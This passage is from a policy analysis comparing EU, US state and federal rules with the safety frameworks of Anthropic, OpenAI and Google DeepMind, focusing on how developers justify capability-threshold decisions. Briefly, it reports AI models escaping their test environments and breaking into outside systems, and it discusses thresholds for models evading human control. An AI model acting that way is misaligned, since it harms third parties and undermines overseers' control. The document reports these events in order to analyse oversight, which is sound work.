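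The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares models with each other, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds describe harm that a model could help someone do. A model too weak to help anyone make a weapon could therefore meet the definition if no other model were more capable. A dangerous model could stop meeting it once more capable ones appeared, although the presumption based on computation would usually still apply to it.

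The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official copy of the law as amended to July 2026, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. This can happen before training is complete, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary of Commission guidance. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission considers how far the training computation exceeds the legal threshold and anything else that affects the model's achieved or expected capabilities.

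A company that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations inefficiently and could show that its model scored well below the leading ones might have a plausible case. OpenAI could hardly make that argument about Astra. The procedure is therefore most useful to providers near the threshold, while developers of the most capable models have to make their arguments about danger outside it.

If the arguments are not good enough, the Commission must reject them, and the model counts as having systemic risk. The Commission doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. In effect, the statute makes it enough that systemic risk can't be ruled out. OSHA lacked this kind of legal support when it assumed that low exposures to benzene were unsafe.

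Article 52 does not separately require the Commission to explain why it rejected a provider's rebuttal, but the EU treaty's general duty to state reasons applies, and the provider can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. An accepted rebuttal is much harder to examine. The Commission must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published, but Article 52 does not require it to publish the arguments that kept a model off the list. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model is missing because the Commission accepted a rebuttal, because the model stayed below the computation threshold, or because its provider failed to notify the Commission.

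### Designations and alerts

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, including one trained with less computation. It must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, counts seven of them, including the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The annex has no rule for weighing them. Since the Commission may consider a model's impact as well as its abilities, popularity could count heavily.

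A provider whose model the Commission has designated may ask for reassessment after six months. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A provider can make a good request only if the original decision identified the facts that mattered. Article 52 offers no such route to a provider that tried and failed to rebut the presumption.

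A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose appointment the European Commission announced on June 1, 2026, can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Under the Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must be "duly reasoned" and describe the relevant facts.

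The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. A majority of the panel must approve an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or demand measures from the provider. If it does none of these, it closes the alert, and the regulation doesn't require it to say why. The regulation does require reasons when the AI Office refuses to obtain a provider's documents for the panel. Extending that duty to closed alerts would be an easy improvement, because taking no action on a warning backed by a majority of the panel matters more than a dispute over documents.

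The panel may also struggle to produce a well-supported alert. At least a third of the members must authorize a request for a provider's documents, and the AI Office may then show the documents only to the member leading the task and two contributors. An alert needs the approval of a majority, or 31 of the 60 members. If it relied on such documents, at least 28 of the members approving it would not have seen them.

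### What the Code of Practice asks a provider to justify

For models already in the systemic-risk category, the Act requires providers to assess and reduce risks but does not specify how to document the results. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides that detail. It is voluntary, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider can show compliance through the Code or by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta declined.

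Signatories set their own risk tiers, defined at least partly by what a model can do, and have to justify how they will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. These tiers are capability thresholds in all but name. Before releasing a model, a signatory prepares a Model Report, which must include:

- a detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, with the safety margins the provider used
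- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the provider decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

The provider must also report its test results and methods, explain its uncertainties and assumptions, and supply a random sample of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must include any reports from independent evaluators or justify not using any.

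Of the laws and codes now in force, the Code comes closest to requiring answers to the seven questions for an adequate rationale, including the seventh, what would change the conclusion. The weak rationale from the invented laboratory trials would clearly fail its requirements, because its author gave no safety margin and no condition for withdrawing the finding. The Code requires less on opposing views and alternatives, since a provider doesn't expressly have to answer its own dissenting advisers or explain why it didn't delay the release.

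The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Commitment 8 of the Code requires a provider to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. This division should make it harder for the team that wants to release a model to be the only judge of its own reasons.

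The main weakness is that the public sees little of this reasoning. The provider gives the full Model Report to the AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model. It has to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Commission also doesn't approve the report before release, so if it finds the reasoning poor, it has to use its enforcement powers afterwards.

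### Enforcement so far

Those powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing a request for information is an offense on its own (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company can also be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

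According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24. The best-known requests concern incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into outside organizations' systems. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

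OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which it found insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Coverage of these first four months describes no designation under Annex XIII and no ruling on a rebuttal, so nobody outside the Commission yet knows what "sufficiently substantiated" means in practice.

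The two cases may settle whether EU law applies to decisions companies make before releasing a model. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers accidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the exemption is broad, a company would not have to explain to the EU why it kept testing a model when it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. Good reasons may matter most in that situation, which OpenAI faced with Astra in August.

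The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since the summer, do not change the classification procedure in Article 52. They mainly postpone rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028.

### Three state laws that ask for a summary

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day, but its duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois legislature borrowed heavily from the other two laws, so the three are similar.

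Each law relies on two kinds of published document. A safety framework describes a large developer's general approach, including the thresholds the developer uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. California defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A transparency report describes a particular model when the developer releases it.

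Readers would look in the transparency report for the reasons behind a threshold determination, but the developer has to provide only a summary. In California, the report must summarize the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes much the same duty in Illinois. Neither law requires the developer to explain how it reached its conclusion from the results, or to mention contrary evidence.

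The weak rationale from the invented example would probably qualify, because it summarizes an assessment and its result. A prosecutor could argue that leaving out the 20-point gain and the two dissenting advisers made the rationale misleading. But the omission would then be punishable only as a kind of deception, because the law contains no separate duty to discuss contrary evidence.

California and Illinois require more when a developer changes its framework. It must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. A developer that raised its definition of "significant help" from 10 points to 20 would therefore have to justify the change, but if it found that a model fell below either threshold, it would only have to provide a summary. A developer can avoid the duty to justify changes most easily by never stating a number. If it leaves "significant" undefined, it can apply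 the term more leniently to the next model without changing the text of its framework.

California also allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The retained information resembles an administrative record, but it contains only what the developer originally wrote down, which may not include its reasoning.

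A large developer in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments for models used only inside the company, normally every three months. The summaries give the state some information about decisions made before release, which EU law may not cover. They are confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with what the company later publishes.

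### False statements and wrong conclusions

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can seek it. Developers have a defense if they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum in Illinois is $3 million, according to Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a vendor's summary.

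These sums are small for the companies concerned. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. At $500 million, an EU fine of 3 percent of revenue would be $15 million, fifteen times California's maximum for one violation, and the gap grows with revenue. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than the penalty.

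Proving that a statement is false would also be difficult. A statement such as "Our experts concluded that the model does not provide significant help" is true if the experts did conclude that, even on poor grounds. To win, the attorney general would probably need internal messages showing that the experts thought otherwise, much as the challengers in the census case needed emails to show that the official reason was contrived. The California and Illinois laws protect whistleblowers, who may be the most likely source of such evidence.

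A developer can also break SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework, as critics have accused OpenAI of doing. This gives the attorney general a clearer rule to enforce, provided the framework is specific. If a company promises to apply stricter safeguards whenever a model passes three of four named tests, anyone can check whether it did, whereas almost any decision would satisfy a promise to make a "holistic" assessment. Schauer's point that a decider may word its reasons vaguely to avoid being bound applies more strongly here, because the state can fine a company for breaking a precise promise but not for declining to make one.

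These laws don't allow any official to reject a developer's reasoning merely because it is bad. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to US securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose facts and lets investors judge them. The comparison is fair, but SB 53 gives people harmed by a model no right to sue, while investors who lose money can sue over misleading disclosures.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could then have contested a developer's judgment itself in court. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. New York is creating an office to oversee developers, but the office will not approve or veto releases.

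Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent firm, with a redacted report for the public. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor could therefore report that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but would have less basis for objecting that the company drew the wrong conclusion from its tests.

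There are reasonable arguments for requiring disclosure without giving officials a veto. State officials have few specialists who could check a biology evaluation, and an official with a veto could be captured by the industry or use the power for political ends, as the Department of War arguably did with its supply-chain label. Disclosure carries less of that risk, but readers need enough information to judge for themselves, and a bare summary often doesn't provide it. If lawmakers want the public to judge, they have a strong reason to require the reasoning as well.

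### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that large developers would have to publish frameworks covering the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development. A document from Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as being "federalized".

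On July 23 the same two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which grew out of that draft. It went to two House committees. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), developers' published frameworks would cover thresholds, risk assessment and deployment decisions. An under secretary of commerce would write rules on the minimum contents of a framework and license the outside organizations that examine the largest developers. Depending on those rules, a federal official could find a framework inadequate, a power that state officials mostly lack. The rules could also require developers to give reasons for each threshold determination, but the summary of the bill doesn't mention such a duty.

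In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relaying a Reuters report). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published any text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether officials would have to give reasons for blocking a model or what standard a court would apply.

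A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only after showing a judge that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has an interest in making models hard to block, but its recent experience also gives it reason to distrust officials' unsupported claims.

The demands on the government's reasons would depend on whether a court must approve the action first or only reviews it afterward. If an agency decides first and a court reviews the decision under the usual tests, the agency can win even if the judge would have decided differently. If the government needs a court order before it can act, it has to persuade the judge that the danger is real, and its explanation counts only as far as the evidence supports it.

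"Imminent" is the more restrictive word in Anthropic's draft. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a government with the same evidence could not have shown that catastrophe was imminent. OpenAI later found that Astra met the threshold, but that finding concerned what the model could do, not whether anyone was about to misuse it. A court that took "imminent" literally might never allow the government to act on a capability threshold. Under the looser language in Ethyl, a modest chance of a very large harm could be enough for the government to act.

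The time a court takes also matters. If an agency wrongly blocks a model, the company loses sales until a court intervenes, which can take weeks even in an urgent case. But if the government has to wait that long for an order, the developer could release the model's weights (the files needed to run it) in the meantime, and nobody could recall them. A statute could allow a short emergency block and then require the government to prove its case, with a less demanding standard than imminence.

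Any of these bills that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Who owes reasons, and who can reject them

The table covers the enacted laws and the proposals under which someone would make or judge a threshold determination. The provider can usually also go to court over EU decisions.

| Law or proposal | Who owes reasons | To whom | Public? | Who can overturn the decision |
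|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rebuttal of the presumption | Provider | Commission | No duty to publish | Commission, by rejecting the arguments |
| EU designation | Commission | Provider | The list names the model | EU courts, or Commission on reassessment |
| EU qualified alert | Scientific panel | AI Office | No express duty to publish | AI Office can close it |
| EU Model Report | Provider that signed the Code | AI Office | Summary, where necessary | Commission, through enforcement |
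| California SB 53 | Large developer, in summary | Public; state for internal use | Yes, with redactions; internal summaries confidential | Nobody; attorney general can sue over violations |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developer, in summary | Public | Yes, with redactions | Nobody; attorney general can sue over violations |
| Illinois law | Large developer, in summary | Public | Yes, with redactions | Nobody; auditor checks compliance |
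| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large developer, in its framework | Public | Yes | Depends on Commerce Department rules |
| Senate draft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Federal court |
| Anthropic draft | Government | Court | Not specified in reports | Judge must agree before a block |

People who might be harmed by a model have very little standing in any of these arrangements. Someone in the EU who thinks a provider has understated a risk can use the AI Office's new complaint tool, but would find it hard to make the Commission act or to challenge its inaction in court. In the three states, they can write to the attorney general. A legislature could give anyone who identified a specific error that might change a "not crossed" finding the right to a written answer, without letting them block releases. The cement manufacturers had that right against the EPA in Portland Cement.

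## What developers promise to write down and publish

Most of these laws require a developer to publish only a summary, and the fuller Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice goes to the AI Office. A developer's own safety framework determines what else it writes down about a threshold decision and how much of that outsiders see. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve developers that have published such a framework. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ a good deal in how much reasoning they require, who approves it and what happens to internal disagreement.

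### Anthropic

Under the version of its policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which accompanies one new model, a Risk Report covers many models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. These include every model the public can use and any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either from automated research or from misalignment (pursuing goals its developer did not intend).

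The report must contain:

- test results and other evidence for each model, along with its safeguards and how well they work
- for each type of threat, the risk that remains after safeguards and whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant threshold
- an overall assessment of risk, and whether and why the benefits justify it
- a review of what has happened since the last report, including departures from the safeguards it described.

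As part of that review, Anthropic has to discuss whether its decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable in light of new information. Courts don't require this of agencies, because they judge a decision on the evidence available at the time. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to explain why it changed a test or a cut-off since the last report, though such an explanation would be closer to what the Fox case requires. It also doesn't require Anthropic to say what would change the conclusion. None of the policy's thresholds concerns cyberattacks, so a Risk Report need not contain a determination like the one OpenAI made about Astra.

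Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees then criticize the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. After approving the report, they send it, their decisions and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with competitors' models.

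The critics at Anthropic write before the decision, when their objections can still affect it. The company keeps their comments, and two bodies outside management read them. Neither of the other companies promises this much. But nobody has to answer the critics. In Portland Cement, the EPA likewise put Striker's analysis in its file and did not respond. Under its policy, Anthropic "may" use the critics' comments to improve the report, and it doesn't promise to publish them. Someone reading the public report can't tell whether the critics were satisfied.

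The public version can leave out material for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. Anthropic must disclose each redaction and tries to justify it briefly, although it warns that the justification will often be very general. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Employees with ordinary clearance receive a lightly redacted one, though until July the policy entitled all of them to the full text. Employees who think the public version is misleading can compare it with their own copy and complain through an internal channel, but they can't publish the missing passages.

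A Risk Report may come months after a release, so the policy also requires analyses of individual models. One is due when Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed. Another is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Because the 30 days start with the company's own determination, a slow assessment delays publication. An internal model that had become much better only at biology would not trigger the second requirement.

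The rules for analyses of a single model are much looser than those for Risk Reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves decisions to deploy a model, but the policy does not require the analysis to include the contents of a Risk Report or go through the same internal criticism, and a system card can serve as the analysis. The public may therefore first learn of a threshold determination from a document with few required contents, and see the fuller argument only after the model has been in use for some time.

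### OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching the framework's critical thresholds. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), Constantin reports that OpenAI believed the framework no longer fit the systems it was building. OpenAI had said in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it still cited that version when it designated Astra as Critical on September 1.

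Under that version, OpenAI first runs automated tests for which it has set indicative thresholds in advance. Staff compile the scores, and anything that affects how to interpret them, in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or expert testing. When a model needs safeguards, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways harm could occur, how well the safeguards work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations in the information.

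The group then makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The leadership can also act without consulting the group. The leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has final authority within the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. However, the framework guarantees the committee only "visibility into processes", whereas Anthropic's board automatically receives each Risk Report and the criticism of it.

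OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. It does not promise to record minority views, and the chief executive doesn't have to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation. In Doody, the English prisoners' case, the minister had to explain any departure from the judges' advice. OpenAI could add a similar rule in one sentence. Employees can already request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for very sensitive information, so some could at least notice when the leadership overruled the group.

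For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its results in each category, its reasoning for the release and any other context that was "decisive". For a model above the High threshold, it also promises to publish information about the safeguards. It can redact or summarize all of this. The Capabilities Report stays inside the company, and OpenAI publishes a system card instead. The word "decisive" weakens the promise because it could exclude evidence that OpenAI considered and discounted, such as an adviser's doubts about a "not crossed" finding.

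OpenAI commits to explaining itself publicly in one situation. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to show that they are.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California and EU law. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new document goes further by requiring the company to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. This promise may carry more legal weight than those in the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI has named the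 new document as its official framework under SB 53, and California can penalize a developer for not following its official framework.

Having two frameworks can confuse readers. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document also covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it uses numbered tiers instead of High and Critical. Some tiers match the older levels almost word for word. For example, the third tier for cyberattacks has the same definition as Critical. Other tiers, such as those for a model's ability to evade human control, have no equivalent in the older framework.

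### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without added safeguards could contribute to severe harm, and Tracked Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to significant but less severe harm. The company also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels. Under the framework's definition, a model reaches one of the tracked levels when its ability to evade basic oversight means that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

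Before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to each level, though it may skip this for small, low-risk releases. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier justification. If a model reaches a level, staff write an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, with a safety case if the level is critical. "The appropriate governance function" must accept that risk before the release.

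The framework does not identify this governance function, so an outsider can't tell who makes the final decision. Its one-paragraph governance section describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated" but doesn't say who has them. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels and the stronger security standard, but it calls the governance section thin and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

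A larger problem is that the framework requires no sign-off for a "not crossed" finding. If the assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the levels, the company deems its risk acceptable. Managers may well review such findings in practice, but these findings most need review when a company judges its own model.

Google DeepMind can also move its alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company may conclude that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, and then adjust the threshold. That is sensible if the test was too easy. But the framework doesn't require Google DeepMind to explain the change publicly, and a threshold does little to bind the company if it can raise the threshold after a model reaches it. A similar issue arose when OpenAI retired two biology tests in the Astra system card, but OpenAI announced the change and gave reasons.

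Google DeepMind's framework also does not require staff to record disagreement or the company to publish a report on each model. The company aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. In practice, it publishes more than the framework requires. On its website, it describes safety reports that contain full evaluation results and plans for reducing risks, with summaries in shorter documents called model cards. It could stop publishing these without breaking the framework, but as a signatory of the EU's Code it would still have to give the AI Office a Model Report.

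| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main internal document | Full Risk Report | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Assessment of remaining risk; safety case at critical levels |
| Final decider | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or designee | Unnamed "governance function" |
| Board's role | Notice after approval; must approve some reports | Can review and reverse | None stated for individual models |
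| Is dissent recorded? | Yes, as internal criticism | Not expressly | Not mentioned |
| Promise to publish internal dissent? | No | No | No |
| Public document | Redacted Risk Report; some single-model analyses | System card | Safety report and model card, by practice |

Employees may criticize a draft less frankly if they expect their comments to be made public, and US law lets agencies withhold many internal deliberations for much the same reason. But a company could publish the strongest objection to its finding, along with its reply, without naming the person who raised it.

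### What a reader needs to check a conclusion

Even a company that keeps all these promises could publish a report that nobody can check. The frameworks require evidence but specify little about how to present it to the public. The STREAM standard from McCaslin and colleagues is more detailed, although it covers only chemical and biological tests. Most of its reporting criteria would also help readers judge other tests.

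Readers first need to know what the model had to do. "Virology troubleshooting" could mean choosing among four answers, where guessing would score 25 percent on average, or writing a solution from scratch. The developer should publish a sample question, if that is safe, and explain how it graded the answers. If another AI model did the grading, the developer should report how often that model agreed with human experts.

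The developer should also describe its effort to draw out the model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 10 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

So the developer could accurately report either 10 percent or 65 percent. The higher figure is more relevant to hacking, where an attacker can quickly see which attempt worked. The lower figure may be closer to the real danger in biology, where checking an attempt can take weeks of laboratory work.

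Developers have sometimes fallen short of these commitments. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). It thought there was little risk of substantially underestimating its models. An internal report recorded these gaps, which nobody could have spotted from the scores alone.

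Refusals cause a similar problem. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Yet the gap between Astra's two scores on the tacit-knowledge test implies that it refused to answer more than a quarter of the questions.

A score also needs a baseline, and the companies use different ones. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A trial whose control group uses today's internet, which is full of AI-written answers, could understate a model's help relative to the first two baselines. If the baseline is human performance, the reader needs to know how many people took the test, their expertise, and the time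 and tools they had.

Sample size determines how much a score can show. If a model answers 60 percent of 50 questions correctly, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069,

which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 46 to 74 percent. If the cut-off is 54 percent, this result can't show which side of it the model's true ability lies on. With 500 questions, the interval would narrow to about 56 to 64 percent, and the model would clearly be above the cut-off.

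That calculation assumes that the questions are independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller points out that tests often contain groups of related questions. Suppose the 50 questions include five on each of ten laboratory protocols. A model that misunderstands one protocol may get all five questions about it wrong. If the correlation between answers about the same protocol is 0.5, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the interval widens to about 36 to 84 percent. Readers can't see this uncertainty if the developer publishes only the 60 percent score.

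Finally, readers need to know what result would have counted as crossing the threshold, and when the developer decided that. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds in advance but makes a holistic judgment afterward. It cautions that a model that passes some tests hasn't necessarily crossed a threshold, although failing them can help rule this out. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will be decisive. It could still write down, before each test, which results would alarm or reassure it. This would leave the final judgment open while making it harder to reinterpret an unwelcome score.

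For cyber tests, a developer should also report how long the model ran, how much computation it used, what tools it had and whether a person helped. If OpenAI had stopped Astra after one hour instead of 29, a report that it "failed to break into the browser" would have meant little.

### How the companies compare in surveys

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling and colleagues, is the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. It scores twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would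 tolerate, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or looked systematically for unknown risks.

These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Aviation regulators can set numerical limits on risk because they have decades of accident data, but AI companies have nothing comparable. The survey also measures what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. And it predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and Google DeepMind's April update. Still, the finding about pausing is hard to excuse on these grounds, since a company doesn't need to estimate probabilities to name a capability that would make it stop.

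Broader indexes provide less information about developers' reasons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, had a panel of experts grade eight companies on 35 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (Winter 2025). Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. The grades reflect safety frameworks as well as matters such as present-day harms and information sharing.

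The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), led by Stanford researchers, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40, though the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Many of the indicators cover topics such as training data and how people use the models, so a high score doesn't show that a company explains its threshold decisions well.

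Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined the published reasoning more directly in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He read reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and concluded that the companies usually don't explain why they think their results show that a model is safe, even when the model scored high on tests of dangerous abilities. This is one critic's reading rather than a scored survey, and all three companies have since revised or begun rewriting their frameworks. But he describes the same fault that State Farm addresses, a missing connection between the facts and the conclusion, and a company could publish all its scores without supplying that connection.

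## Published threshold decisions measured against the tests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published threshold decisions in enough detail to check against the seven questions for an adequate rationale. A company that does well on these questions has explained its decision well, but it may still be wrong about its model.

### Claude Opus 4, an early cannot-rule-out finding

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections, which it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy at the time required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced that it was adding them as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out this ability, as it had for every earlier model. It had not found that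 Opus 4 had the ability.

One of Anthropic's main tests asked people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25 percent on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored 42 percent, about 1.7 times as high, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections, so a reader can see roughly how much help with planning it was prepared to tolerate, although it had weighed other tests too.

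The stated conclusion fits this evidence. A better plan is still some way from a working weapon, so the scores could not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but the gain was large enough to make that hard to rule out. Anthropic also explained why it applied the protections despite this uncertainty. It argued that testing takes longer as models approach a threshold, and that using the protections early would let it improve them before they became essential. It said it might remove or adjust them if further study put Opus 4 below the threshold, but it did not specify what result would lead it to do so.

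On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic changed one of the requirements it had to meet. The ASL-3 security standard, which covers protection against model theft, had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people it was meant to stop, and Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft, and that few employees were capable of theft anyway.

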